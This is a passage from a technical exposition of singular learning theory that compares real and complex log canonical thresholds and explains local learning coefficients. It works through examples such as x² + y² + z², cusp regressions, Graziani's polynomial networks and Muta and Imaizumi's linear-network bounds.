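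### Three definitions of the complex threshold

Let f be a holomorphic function of d complex variables that vanishes at the origin. The analytic definition uses an integral:

lct(f) = the supremum of all s > 0 for which |f|^(−2s) is integrable near the origin.

The algebraic definition uses the exponents N of f and h of the Jacobian along each component of a complex resolution:

lct(f) = the minimum of (h+1)/N, over all components that meet the preimage of the origin.

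*IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (Mustaţă, 2011) proves that the two agree by changing variables in the integral. Multiplication by a complex number c scales areas by |c|², so a holomorphic map scales volumes by the squared modulus of its Jacobian. Each coordinate u therefore contributes the integral of |u|^(2h−2sN) over a disc. In polar coordinates this is 2π ∫ ρ^(2h−2sN+1) dρ, which is finite exactly when s < (h+1)/N.

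Over the reals, the corresponding integral is ∫ |u|^(h−sN) du, and it converges under the same condition. The complex definition has a factor of 2 in the exponent of f, and the real one does not, because a complex variable has two real dimensions. With this factor, the function f = x has threshold 1 in both settings. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* uses an equivalent convention, which requires |f|^(−s) to be locally square-integrable over the complex numbers and locally integrable over the reals.

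The name "log canonical threshold" comes from a third definition. For c > 0, the expression dx₁ ⋯ dx_d / f^c in resolved coordinates has the factor u^(h−cN) du along a component. The exponent h − cN is the component's discrepancy. The space and c times the zero set of f form a pair, which geometers call log canonical if every discrepancy is at least −1. The expression then has no pole worse than du/u, the differential of log u. "Canonical" refers to the canonical class, which describes the zeros and poles of such expressions. Since h − cN ≥ −1 means c ≤ (h+1)/N, lct(f) is the largest c for which the pair is log canonical.

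The cut-off is at −1 because once a discrepancy falls below −1, the discrepancies have no lower bound. Blowing up the intersection of two components with discrepancies a and a′ creates a component with discrepancy a + a′ + 1. If a and a′ are both at least −1, the new discrepancy is no lower than either of them, so checking one resolution is enough. If a = −1 − ε with ε > 0, the new discrepancy is a′ − ε. Blowing up the intersection of the new component with the component of discrepancy a subtracts another ε, and we can repeat this step forever. Kollár introduces the threshold as an invariant that remains useful for singularities of this kind.

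Log canonical pairs are central to the minimal model program, which looks for a simplest representative among varieties that agree outside smaller subsets. According to Mustaţă, they form the largest class for which one can hope to carry out the program. Lower bounds on thresholds also help prove that certain varieties cannot be parametrised by rational functions, and a related invariant gives a criterion for the existence of Kähler–Einstein metrics.

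Vyacheslav Shokurov, who brought the threshold into birational geometry, conjectured that the set of possible thresholds in a fixed dimension contains no infinite increasing sequence. Tommaso de Fernex, Lawrence Ein and Mustaţă proved this for functions on smooth varieties. In two variables, for example, the largest threshold below 1 is 5/6, the value for the cusp a² − b³.

### Why the real threshold is never smaller

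Suppose that f has real coefficients. Hironaka's theorem then gives a resolution whose blow-ups all have real equations, so the same resolution serves both settings. The real threshold takes the minimum of (h+1)/N over only the components with real points above the origin, and a minimum over fewer numbers cannot be smaller, so

rlct(f) ≥ lct(f).

The function x² + y² + z² shows that the inequality can be strict. Blow up the origin with x = u, y = uv and z = uw:

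f = u²(1 + v² + w²), with Jacobian u².

The component u = 0 has N = 2 and h = 2, so its ratio is 3/2. The component 1 + v² + w² = 0 has N = 1 and h = 0, so its ratio is 1, but it has no real points. So lct(f) = 1 and rlct(f) = 3/2. The real threshold equals d/2, the usual value for a regular model, with d = 3 parameters.

The real and complex thresholds can differ even when the real threshold is at most 1. Jaudon points out that (x² + y² + z²)^k has complex threshold 1/k and real threshold 3/(2k). The polynomial x² + y² + 1 has no real zeros, so its real threshold is infinite, but its complex threshold is 1 along its complex zeros.

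In two variables, lct(f) and rlct(f) are equal at every real zero, as Jaudon also proves. For instance, a pair of complex conjugate branches cannot lower lct(f) below rlct(f). If f vanishes to order M along each branch, the pair adds at least 2M to the exponent N of the first blow-up. That blow-up has h = 1, so its ratio is at most 2/(2M) = 1/M, and the line it creates has real points. Complex methods therefore give the correct λ near the true parameter when a model has two parameters and the true parameter is in the interior, but they can give the wrong multiplicity, as they do for a² + b².

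The thresholds also agree when f is a product of real linear factors, in any number of variables. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) uses a resolution that blows up only intersections of the hyperplanes where the factors vanish. These intersections are real linear spaces, so every component has real points. An intersection of codimension r has the ratio r/N, where N is the number of factors that vanish on it, counted with multiplicity. For ab(a − b), the three lines meet at the origin, where the ratio is 2/3. Each line alone has ratio 1, so the threshold is 2/3. The regression y = ab(a − b)x + noise with a true function of zero has K proportional to the square of this product, which halves the threshold to λ = 1/3.

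### What this means for the divergence

The gap matters in learning theory because K is never negative. A real function that vanishes somewhere usually changes sign, and its zeros then form a set of codimension 1. K doesn't change sign, so its zero set W₀ can easily have higher codimension. Saito calls a function exceptional when its real zero set has codimension above 1, and ordinary otherwise.

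K is exceptional whenever λ > 1/2 and the true parameters lie in the interior. If W₀ contained a piece of codimension 1, K would be an even power of a coordinate times a positive factor near a typical point of that piece, and λ would be at most 1/2. More generally, K is at most a constant times the squared distance to W₀, so λ is at most c/2 if W₀ contains a smooth piece of codimension c.

The complex zero set of K, by contrast, always has codimension 1. Near a typical point of it, K is a power of a complex coordinate, so lct(K) ≤ 1 for every model, however large λ is. A formula of Kollár's shows where the information is lost. If f and g depend on separate variables, the complex threshold of f + g is

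min(1, lct(f) + lct(g)).

For a sum of non-negative real functions in separate variables, the real thresholds add, without the cap of 1 that applies over the complex numbers. Each squared weight wᵢ² has threshold 1/2 in both settings, but a sum of 100 such squares has real threshold 50 and complex threshold 1. Over the complex numbers, squares can cancel, so the sum also has zeros at non-real parameters.

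A better comparison uses the functions whose squares make up K. Suppose K = f₁² + … + fᵣ², and let I be the ideal that these functions generate, which consists of all their combinations with analytic coefficients. The complex threshold of I is the supremum of s for which

(|f₁|² + … + |fᵣ|²)^(−s)

is integrable near the origin. The absolute values prevent the squares from cancelling. Since |K| is at most |f₁|² + … + |fᵣ|², its negative powers are at least as large, so lct(K) ≤ ½ lct(I). The resolution argument also applies to ideals and gives lct(I) ≤ rlct(I) = 2λ. Together,

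lct(K) ≤ ½ lct(I) ≤ λ.

The ideal therefore never gives a worse lower bound than K itself. For a regular model, the functions are the coordinates w₁, …, w_d, and their only common complex zero is the origin. Blowing up the origin gives N = 1 and h = d − 1, so lct(I) = d and the bound equals λ = d/2.

The bound is also exact for some singular models. Graziani treats networks observed through Gaussian noise and assumes that the map from weights to functions has the same rank k near every true parameter. In a suitable coordinate system, the fitting errors then generate the same ideal as k of the coordinates. That ideal has complex threshold k, and Graziani's theorem gives λ = k/2 with multiplicity 1 if some true parameter lies in the interior.

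The improvement disappears when the generator itself has extra complex zeros. An example is the regression y = (a² + b² + c²)x + noise, where the true function is zero, the noise variance is 1/2 and E[x²] = 1. Here K = r⁴, where r is the distance of (a, b, c) from the origin. The ideal I has the single generator a² + b² + c², whose complex threshold is 1, so lct(K) and ½ lct(I) are both 1/2, but the real threshold λ is 3/4.

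### Saito's jumping numbers

Jumping numbers extend the comparison beyond the threshold. A real jumping number of f is an exponent α at which the set of analytic functions g with |g| |f|^(−α) locally integrable shrinks. The smallest is rlct(f), where g = 1 leaves the set. When f = K, the others are the learning coefficients that K would have under priors proportional to some |g|.

Saito computes all of them when the lowest-degree part of f has no real zeros except the origin. If f has d variables and that part has degree e, a single blow-up resolves the real function, and the real jumping numbers are

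d/e, (d+1)/e, (d+2)/e, ….

One instance of Saito's main example is

K = (a² + b² + c²)² + a⁶ + 2b⁶ + 3c⁶.

Here d = 3 and e = 4, so the real jumping numbers are 3/4, 1, 5/4, 3/2 and so on. A prior proportional to |g|, where g vanishes to order j at the origin, gives λ = (3 + j)/4. The complex jumping numbers are 2/3, 5/6, 1 and every number obtained by adding a positive integer to one of these. The two lists share only whole numbers, so the complex list does not contain 3/4, the value of λ when j = 0.

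In the complex case, a number α > 1 is a jumping number of f exactly when α − 1 is. The complex definition requires |g|² |f|^(−2α) to be locally integrable, and for α ≥ 1 this is possible only if f divides g. The real function f = x² + y² + z² does not have this property, because its smallest jumping number is 3/2 and so 1/2 is not one. Since 1/f is integrable near the origin in three dimensions, integrability at α = 1 does not force f to divide g.

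### Signs and jets

A real function f that changes sign has a separate threshold on each side of zero. Jaudon defines rlct⁺(f) by integrating |f|^(−s) only where f ≥ 0, and rlct⁻(f) by integrating only where f ≤ 0. The smaller of the two is rlct(f). The distinction doesn't matter for K, because the region K ≤ 0 is W₀, which has zero volume. Therefore rlct⁻(K) is infinite and rlct⁺(K) = λ.

The signs do matter for a function whose square is K. In Jaudon's example f = x⁹ + y⁴ + x⁴y², the positive threshold is 3/8 and the negative one is 7/18. Only x⁹ can be negative, and it outweighs x⁴y² only where x < 0 and |y| < |x|^(5/2). Integrating |f|^(−s) over this region gives ∫ |x|^(5/2−9s) dx, up to a constant, which converges for s < 7/18.

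If f(a,b) is the slope in a regression and the true slope is zero, the posterior odds of a negative slope therefore shrink as n grows, but only like n^(−1/144), which is too slow to settle the sign at any practical sample size.

Jaudon also obtains the real threshold by counting conditions on curves. A k-jet is a curve w(t) whose coordinates are polynomials in t of degree at most k. Let c_k be the codimension of the set of real k-jets for which f(w(t)) has no terms up to t^k. Then

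rlct(f) = the infimum of c_k/(k+1), over all k ≥ 0.

So the threshold is the smallest number of conditions per power of t needed to make f vanish along a curve. Mustaţă had proved the complex version. The formula resembles the count of solutions modulo p^k, with t in place of the prime p.

For f = x² + y² + z² and k = 1, a jet has the form w(t) = w₀ + w₁t, where w₀ and w₁ are vectors. Then f(w(t)) = w₀·w₀ + 2(w₀·w₁)t + …, and both displayed terms must vanish. Over the reals, w₀·w₀ = 0 forces w₀ = 0, which imposes three conditions for two powers of t, a ratio of 3/2. Over the complex numbers, w₀ can be nonzero with w₀·w₀ = 0, so the two equations impose only two conditions and the ratio is 1.

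### Which complex theorems carry over

The table compares properties of the complex threshold, most of them from Mustaţă's notes, with the real case. Here m is the lowest degree in the Taylor series of f at the origin.

| Property of the complex threshold | Real threshold |
|---|---|
| It is the smallest ratio (h+1)/N in a resolution | True, for components with real points |
| It lies between 1/m and d/m | True |
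| Raising f to the power k divides it by k | True |
| It is at most the codimension of the zero set | True, for the real zero set |
| For ideals in separate variables, thresholds add | True |
| Enlarging an ideal cannot lower it | True |
| For a single function it is at most 1 | False for x² + y² + z² |
| Jumping numbers above 1 repeat with period 1 | False for x² + y² + z² |
| A small change in f cannot lower it | False for x² + y² + z² + tz |
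| Restricting f to a smooth hypersurface cannot raise it | False for x² + y² + z² + v³ |
| For a sum of two ideals, it is at most the sum of the thresholds | False |
| Dropping terms above degree k changes it by at most d/(k+1) | False |

The bounds 1/m and d/m are the most practical of the true statements. The lower bound follows from rlct(f) ≥ lct(f), and the upper comes from the first blow-up, whose component always has real points. For the cusp regression, K has lowest degree 4, so λ must lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and its value is 5/12.

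### Where small changes lower the threshold

Lower semicontinuity means that a small change in f cannot lower the threshold at a point, which matches the intuition that special functions are more singular than their neighbours. The real threshold violates it in Jaudon's family f_t = x² + y² + z² + tz. At t = 0 the real zero set is the origin and the real threshold there is 3/2. For any other t, the real zero set is a sphere of radius |t|/2 through the origin. The gradient of f_t at the origin is then nonzero, so f_t can serve as a coordinate there and the real threshold is 1. The complex threshold at the origin is 1 for every t.

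The same thing happens in learning when the true function changes. Take the regression with slope a² + b² + c² again, and let the true slope be s. At s = 0, K = r⁴ and λ = 3/4. For a small s > 0, K = (r² − s)² vanishes on a sphere and λ = 1/2. So λ is larger when the true function is zero, the reverse of Graziani's network b·aʳ·xʳ, where λ drops in that case. The value λ = 1/2 describes the evidence only when n is well above 1/s², which is enough data to distinguish the sphere from a point. With s = 0.01 and n well below 10,000, the evidence still behaves as if λ were 3/4.

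Jaudon offers a second family, x² + y² + tz², as a counterexample to semicontinuity, but it is not one. Its real threshold is 1 at t = 0 and never lower nearby. It does contradict the real version of a different theorem. Alexander Varchenko proved that the complex threshold stays constant in a connected family whose Milnor number is constant. This number counts the simple critical points into which an isolated critical point splits after a small perturbation. For all nonzero complex t, a connected set, the family has Milnor number 1 and complex threshold 1. Yet the real threshold is 3/2 at t = 1 and 1 at t = −1. (Jaudon uses x² + y² + z² + tz for this purpose, but its critical point moves away from the origin when t ≠ 0, so the Milnor number at the origin drops to 0.)

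Inversion of adjunction is the theorem that restricting f to a smooth hypersurface cannot raise the complex threshold. Jaudon's counterexample over the reals is

f = x² + y² + z² + v³, restricted to v = 0.

For each v < 0, the real zeros of f form a sphere of radius |v|^(3/2), and these spheres make up a three-dimensional surface ending at the origin. The threshold is 1 near the surface's smooth points, and the origin does not lower it. Setting v = 0 leaves x² + y² + z², whose threshold is 3/2. If f is the slope of a regression and the true slope is zero, fixing v = 0 removes one of the four parameters but raises λ from 1/2 to 3/4.

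Theorems whose proofs over the complex numbers use inversion of adjunction can also fail over the reals. One such theorem says that the threshold of a sum of ideals is at most the sum of their thresholds. With this f, the ideals generated by f and by v each have real threshold 1. Their sum is the ideal generated by x² + y² + z² and v, whose real threshold is 3/2 + 1 = 5/2, which exceeds the bound of 2.

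The bound on truncation errors also fails for the real threshold. Replacing v³ with v^k for a large odd k leaves the real threshold at 1, because v^k is still negative for v < 0. Dropping the term leaves x² + y² + z², whose threshold is 3/2. The error is 1/2 for every odd k, whereas the complex bound would be 4/k. For the regression with slope f, replacing the slope with a Taylor polynomial that omits v^k gives λ = 3/4 instead of 1/2, however large k is.

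## How does the learning coefficient depend on the neighbourhood of a parameter?

The learning coefficient describes a whole parameter space, while most of the thresholds in the previous section describe a function near a single point. To connect the two, take a true parameter w* and integrate only over B, the part of W inside a small closed ball around w*:

ζ(z; w*) = ∫_B K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is minus the largest pole of this local zeta function, and the local multiplicity m(w*) is the order of that pole. Neither depends on the ball's radius once the radius is small enough, because the points that a resolution maps to w* form a compact set. Finitely many charts centred on those points therefore cover the preimage of a small ball, and the exponents at the centres determine λ(w*) and m(w*). If K(w*) > 0, a small enough ball contains no zeros of K, so λ(w*)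 is infinite.

### The global pair is the smallest local pair

To compare pairs, Lin calls (λ₁, m₁) smaller than (λ₂, m₂) if λ₁ < λ₂, or if λ₁ = λ₂ and m₁ > m₂. For large n, this orders pairs by the size of the penalty λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The pair (λ, m) for all of W is the minimum of the local pairs under this order. The proof has four steps.

1. Around each point of W, choose a ball small enough for its local pair to have settled. Since W is compact, finitely many of these balls cover it. Call their centres w₁, …, w_N.
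2. Choose a partition of unity σ₁, …, σ_N on W, where σ_i is zero outside the i-th ball and positive at w_i. Then ζ(z) is the sum of the integrals ∫ K^z φ σ_i dw.
3. Because σ_i is positive at w_i, the i-th integral has the local pair at w_i. All the integrands are non-negative, so the leading terms at the largest pole cannot cancel. The pair of the sum is therefore the smallest of the N local pairs.
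4. We can add any other point w to the list of centres without changing ζ. The global pair is therefore no larger than the local pair at w, which makes it the minimum over all of W.

Both *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) and Sergeant-Perthuis et al. define the global threshold as this minimum. The theorem shows that their definition agrees with the one based on the zeta function.

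The same argument works inside a small ball around w*, where the ball's pair is the minimum of the local pairs at its points. So no point close enough to w* can have a smaller pair than w* itself. This is a form of lower semicontinuity, and it holds over the reals because K stays fixed while the point moves. Lower semicontinuity can fail over the reals when the function itself changes, as x² + y² + z² + tz does when t varies.

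### Changes that leave the local pair alone

A smooth prior that is positive at w* lies between two positive constants on a small ball around w*. For z > −λ(w*), the local zeta function therefore lies between those constants times the integral of K^z over the ball. The zeta function and the integral grow at the same rate as z falls to −λ(w*), so such a prior affects neither λ(w*) nor m(w*). *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* uses this comparison to drop the prior from its notation.

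A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse doesn't change the local pair either, because it multiplies volumes by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, which lies between two positive constants on a small ball. *The Local Learning Coefficient*, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, makes the same argument with volumes and contrasts λ(w*) with measures of flatness based on second derivatives, which do change with the coordinates. In the product model, replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) gives the same function ab but multiplies the curvature across the edge b = 0 by c². The local pair is (1/2, 1) at both (a, 0) and (ca, 0).

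### How posterior mass moves as n grows

The cusp regression has K = (a² − b³)². At every smooth point of the curve a² = b³, K is the square of a local coordinate, so the local pair is (1/2, 1). At the cusp the pair is (5/12, 1), as we found using the three blow-ups. The cusp alone therefore sets the global λ to 5/12, even though every parameter on the curve gives the same distribution and so fits any data set equally well.

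To see what this does to the posterior, leave out sampling noise and weight each parameter by exp(−nK), with a uniform prior on [−1,1]². The total weight is approximately

1.76 n^(−5/12) − 0.89 n^(−1/2),

and the part with b > 1/4, well away from the cusp, is 0.89 n^(−1/2). That part holds 19% of the weight at n = 10⁶ and 5% at n = 10¹². Eventually, halving it takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data, because the two exponents differ by only 1/12.

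Mass also concentrates where the multiplicity is larger, but more slowly. In the product model, λ(w*) is 1/2 at every true parameter, while m(w*) is 2 at the corner and 1 elsewhere. The share of the mass where a or b exceeds 0.1 falls only from 58% at n = 10⁶ to 31% at n = 10¹².

In general, the posterior odds of a small ball around w₁ against one around w₂ grow like

n^(λ(w₂) − λ(w₁)) (log n)^(m(w₁) − m(w₂)),

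times a random factor whose typical size does not change with n. Both w₁ and w₂ must be true parameters for this to hold. When the coefficients differ by several units, the shift is fast.

*Programs as Singularities*, by Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani, applies this comparison to computer programs. Its parameters are noisy codes for Turing machines, with a probability distribution over the possible values of each entry, so ordinary programs are points in a continuous space. Two programs that compute the same correct outputs are both true parameters, but their local coefficients can differ, so the posterior can still distinguish them. For example, if a program corrects errors as it runs, many low-order Taylor terms of the divergence vanish, which gives an upper bound on the program's coefficient.

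Murfet and Troiani also point out that a wrong program with a small coefficient can have more posterior mass than a correct one at moderate n. Suppose a wrong parameter has a divergence of 0.001 and a coefficient 2 lower than that of a correct parameter. Its extra loss, 0.001n, exceeds its advantage, 2 log n, only after n ≈ 20,000. Sampling noise can move this crossover by several thousand observations.

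### Local minima of the loss

The comparison with a wrong parameter needs a broader definition, because λ(w*) as defined above is infinite when K(w*) > 0. Lau and colleagues take w* to be any local minimum of the expected loss L(w), the mean of −log p(x|w). They choose a closed ball around w* in which L is never below L(w*). If V(ε) is the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(w*) < ε, then for small ε

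V(ε) ≈ c ε^(λ(w*)) (−log ε)^(m(w*)−1).

Since L and K differ by a constant, this amounts to using K(w) − K(w*) in the local zeta function. In terms of information, specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes −log₂(the region's share of the ball's volume) bits. When m(w*) = 1, halving a small tolerance ε therefore adds λ(w*) bits. The definition excludes saddle points, since every ball around a saddle contains parameters with a lower loss.

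The volume law concerns only the shape of L. To conclude that the free energy of the ball is

nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n + O_p(1),

Lau and colleagues also assume that the prior is positive at w* and that no other minimiser in the ball has a smaller coefficient than w*. The second assumption always holds in a small enough ball, by the semicontinuity above.

The third assumption is the variance condition from Watanabe's theorem, applied inside the ball. It can fail when w* does not reproduce the true distribution, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for their experiments on real data.

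### Boundaries and priors that vanish

At a boundary point, the shape of W matters as well as K. Lin's example is the function xy² near the origin, on two wedges that together fill a corner of the plane:

- On 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ ε, the integral of (xy²)^(−s) is ε^(2−3s)/[(1−s)(2−3s)], so the threshold is 2/3.
- On 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ ε, it is ε^(2−3s)/[(1−2s)(2−3s)], so the threshold is 1/2.

The function vanishes to second order along the line y = 0, which is an edge of the second wedge, so the threshold there is 1/2. The first wedge touches this line only at the origin, so its threshold comes from how the function scales at that point. Multiplying x and y by t multiplies area by t² and the function by t³, which gives 2/3. In the regression y = ab²x + noise with a true function of zero, K is proportional to a²b⁴, the square of ab², so these values halve. With non-negative weights, λ at the origin is 1/3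 when a ≤ b and 1/4 when b ≤ a.

A boundary can only raise the local pair or leave it unchanged, because removing part of a ball reduces the integral of a non-negative function. Lin considers boundary effects critical in model selection, since the parameter space of a simple model often lies on the boundary of a more complex one. For instance, a two-component mixture becomes a one-component model when a mixing weight reaches zero.

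A prior that vanishes on part of W₀ has a similar effect, because its exponents in resolved coordinates add to the h_j and raise the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In the product model, the prior density 2a vanishes on one edge of the square and changes the zeta function to 1/[(z+1)(2z+1)], which leaves λ at 1/2 but lowers m from 2 to 1. The density 4ab vanishes on both edges and gives 1/(z+1)², so λ rises to 1.

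A prior can also stop a special point from having a lower local λ than its neighbours. In the cusp regression, suppose the prior density is proportional to |b|, which is zero at the cusp and positive on the rest of the curve. In the final chart b = u²v, so the ratio 5/12 becomes 7/12. The curve's ratio of 1/2 is now the smaller one, so the local λ at the cusp is 1/2, the same as at neighbouring points on the curve.

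### Where does the minimum lie?

The minimum theorem would be easier to use if we knew which true parameters to examine. A natural guess is a point where K has the highest order, where order means the lowest degree of the nonzero terms in the Taylor series at that point. Lin's Conjecture 2.9 makes this guess precise. It divides W into connected pieces on which the local pair is constant, and separately into connected pieces on which the order is constant. The conjecture is that both divisions are stratifications, meaning that a piece that meets the closure of another lies entirely within that closure, and that, for a smooth positive prior, every piece of the first kind lies inside a piece of the second. Lin concludes that the smallest threshold must occur at a point of highest order.

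There appears to be no published proof or disproof of the conjecture, but it fails for a network with two weights. Graziani's network b·a²·x² with a true function of zero has K proportional to a⁴b². The local pair is (1/4, 1) everywhere on the line a = 0, including the origin. The order of K on that line is 4 except at the origin, where it is 6, so the order can vary on a piece where the pair is constant. The first division is also not a stratification, because the line a = 0 meets the closure of the half-line b = 0, a > 0 at the origin but does not lie within it.

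The highest order does include a minimising point in that example, but not always. Consider the regression

y = a[(a−1)² + b² + c²]x + noise,

with a true function of zero. Near (1, 0, 0), K is comparable to the fourth power of the distance from that point, so its order is 4 and λ(w*) = 3/4. On the plane a = 0, the order is only 2, but λ(w*) = 1/2. A search restricted to the point of highest order would overestimate λ.

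A theorem of Miki Aoyagi makes the search much simpler for homogeneous functions. Suppose that K is comparable to f₁² + … + fᵣ², where multiplying w by t multiplies each f_i by a power of t. Then the smallest local pair is at the origin. For any true parameter w and any t > 0, the rescaling from w to tw is an invertible change of coordinates that multiplies each f_i by a nonzero constant, so w and tw have the same local pair. As t goes to zero, tw enters every ball around the origin, so by semicontinuity the pair at the origin is no larger than the pair at w. The argument also works when the variables scale by different powers of t, as they do for the cusp.

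A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, and the entries of the product of these matrices are homogeneous in the weights. If the true function is zero, the local learning coefficient is therefore smallest at the origin, though it may be equally small at other parameters.

### Singular points in the space of functions

The singularities discussed so far are in the parameter space, but the space of functions a model can represent can also be singular. Graziani shows that λ drops at some of that space's singular points but not at others.

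Two models with a single parameter t illustrate the difference. In both, each observation is a point in the plane drawn from a Gaussian whose mean is a function of t.

- If the mean is (t²−1, t³−t), the curve of means crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1. When the true mean is the origin, K is proportional to (t²−1)²(t²+1). This has an ordinary quadratic zero at each of the two parameters, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as everywhere else on the curve.
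- If the mean is (t², t³), the curve has a cusp at the origin. K is proportional to t⁴ + t⁶, so λ = 1/4.

The self-crossing, or node, involves two separate parameters, and each local zeta function covers only one of them. The second parameter increases the evidence only by a constant factor. At the cusp, the derivative of the mean with respect to t vanishes, which changes K near a single parameter.

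Graziani's theorems concern polynomial networks, which alternate linear maps with raising each hidden value to a fixed power. Such a network computes the same polynomial if we multiply the incoming weights of a hidden neuron by a nonzero constant and divide its outgoing weights by that constant raised to the activation power. Let d now be the number of weights minus the dimension of the group of these symmetries. For a fully connected network, d is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Let r be the rank at w* of the Jacobian matrix of the map from weights to polynomials. This rank is the number of independent ways the polynomial can change to first order when the weights change slightly.

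The theorems apply to "full" parameters, which have no inactive or redundant neurons, so r is at most d. If every true parameter in W is full and has rank d, and at least one is in the interior, the constant-rank theorem from the previous section gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. This is the value at a typical function, and it also holds at nodes. In one network that Graziani treats, d is 8 and three separate families of parameters produce the same singular function. All of them have rank 8, so λ = 4 and m = 1. But if the rank drops to r < d at a full parameter in the interior, then

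λ(w*) ≤ (d + r)/4 < d/2.

The bound comes from counting directions. Removing the symmetries leaves d coordinates. The r independent first-order changes can serve as coordinates u, and the other d − r coordinates v affect the polynomial only to second order or higher. K is therefore at most a constant times |u|² + |v|⁴. The thresholds of these two terms are r/2 and (d−r)/4, which add up to (d+r)/4. For the one-parameter cusp, d = 1 and r = 0, so the bound is 1/4, which is the exact value.

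The boundary of W complicates the first theorem. The symmetries can make weights arbitrarily large, so the set of true parameters always reaches the boundary when W is compact. If the rank drops only on the boundary, λ depends on the boundary's shape at those points, as in Lin's wedges.

Graziani uses a theorem about fully connected networks from *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) to rule out rank drops in deep networks. The paper proves that when the activation power is large enough, the rank drops exactly at subnetworks, which are parameters with a hidden neuron that we can remove without changing the function. Such a neuron is either inactive, meaning that all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, or redundant, meaning that its incoming weights are proportional to those of another neuron in the same layer.

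The theorem requires an activation power above 9(D(D−1))^(L−1), where L is the number of weight matrices and D is the largest width after the input layer. For L = 3 and D = 10, the power must exceed 72,900, so the theorem does not cover deep networks with ordinary activation powers. For networks with one hidden layer, a power of 3 is enough to rule out rank drops at full parameters if the hidden layer is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output.

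### Local coefficients in models with many parameters

The rank also gives a lower bound. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum w* of an analytic expected loss,

rank of the Hessian at w* ≤ 2λ(w*).

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Suitable coordinates split the excess loss near w* into |u|² plus a non-negative function of the other coordinates, where the number of entries in u is the rank. Dropping the second term can only lower the threshold, and |u|² has threshold equal to half the rank. For Graziani's networks, the Hessian of K at a true parameter has the same rank r as the Jacobian. The two results together therefore confine the local coefficient at a full interior parameter to

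r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ (d + r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi's main example is a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, whose true function has rank 1. One hidden unit is enough to compute this function, so the other is spare. The network has 26 weights, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 13. Three parameters that compute the true function have different local coefficients:

| Weights of the spare unit | Hessian rank | λ(w*) |
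|---|---|---|
| Zero incoming, nonzero outgoing | 14 | 7 |
| Nonzero incoming, zero outgoing | 21 | 10.5 |
| Both zero | 12 | 7 |

In suitable coordinates, K is comparable to a sum of 12 squares plus |p|²|q|², where p has 2 entries from the spare unit's incoming weights and q has 9 from its outgoing weights. The 12 squares contribute 6 to λ. If only p is zero, the last term adds 2/2, so λ is 7. If only q is zero, it adds 9/2, so λ is 10.5. If both are zero, the smaller value applies and λ is 7, although the last term contributes nothing to the Hessian there. At n = 10,000, the difference of 3.5 favours a neighbourhood of a parameter where only p is zero over one where only q is zero by a factor of about 10¹⁴, apart from constants.

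Muta and Imaizumi also bound a covering number. This is the smallest number of loss functions needed to approximate, to within τ, every loss function whose parameter is in a ball of radius δ around a global minimiser w₀. For τ > Cδ², the bound is

(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w₀)),

where A and C are constants. The number of parameters does not appear in the exponent. The proof first obtains the bound with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ(w₀), which is at least as large. The version with the rank is therefore at least as tight. Muta and Imaizumi argue that λ is still useful because the eigenvalues of a real network's Hessian often decay gradually, which makes the exact rank hard to determine.

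The covering bound leads to a guarantee for any trained parameter that lies in the ball, whether or not the training was Bayesian. With high probability, its expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most

96 √(2λ(w₀)AM/n) + Cδ² + η,

where M bounds the loss and η is a margin that sets the probability. With λ(w₀) = 7, A = M = 1 and n = 10⁶, the first term alone is 0.36, and Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. By comparison, λ/n, the leading term of the Bayesian prediction error, is 0.000007.

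## When can the divergence be replaced by a simpler function or an ideal?

Several calculations in earlier sections replaced K with a simpler, "comparable" function, usually a sum of squares of polynomials. The replacement leaves λ and m unchanged if the two functions stay within constant factors of each other near the true parameters.

### The comparison rule

Suppose that, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂,

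c₁ f(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ c₂ f(w)

for every w in a neighbourhood of W₀. Then K and f have the same λ and the same m. To prove this, we need only integrate over that neighbourhood, because the rest of W adds no poles. Raising the inequalities to the power −s, with s > 0, reverses them:

c₂^(−s) ∫ f^(−s) φ dw ≤ ∫ K^(−s) φ dw ≤ c₁^(−s) ∫ f^(−s) φ dw.

The two integrals therefore become infinite at the same value, s = λ. As s rises to λ, each grows like 1/(λ − s) raised to the multiplicity of its pole. Their ratio stays between two positive constants, so the multiplicities are equal.

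Half of the inequality gives half of the conclusion. If c₁f ≤ K, then the λ of K is at least that of f.

The rule covers only the largest pole. On [0,1] with a uniform prior, w² and w²(1+w)² differ by a factor of at most 4, and both have λ = 1/2, but only the second function's zeta function has another pole, at −1. The replacement can also change the constants in the volume law and the averaged evidence.

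### From the divergence to a sum of squares

Take a model with finitely many outcomes, where outcome i has probability p_i(w) in the model and q_i in truth. Let t_i = p_i(w)/q_i. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so Σ q_i(t_i − 1) = 0, and we can add this sum to K without changing it:

K(w) = Σ q_i (t_i − 1 − log t_i).

The Taylor expansion of the logarithm gives t − 1 − log t = ½(t−1)² − ⅓(t−1)³ + …. For t near 1, this lies between two positive multiples of (t−1)². If every q_i is positive, every t_i is close to 1 near W₀, so K is comparable to

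Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)².

The logarithms have gone. In many models the p_i are polynomials in the parameters, and then so is this sum.

Regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ² needs no approximation, because K is exactly the mean squared difference between the model's function and the true one, divided by 2σ². Suppose the difference is a finite sum Σ g_j(w) e_j(x). Then

K(w) = g(w)ᵀ C g(w) / (2σ²),

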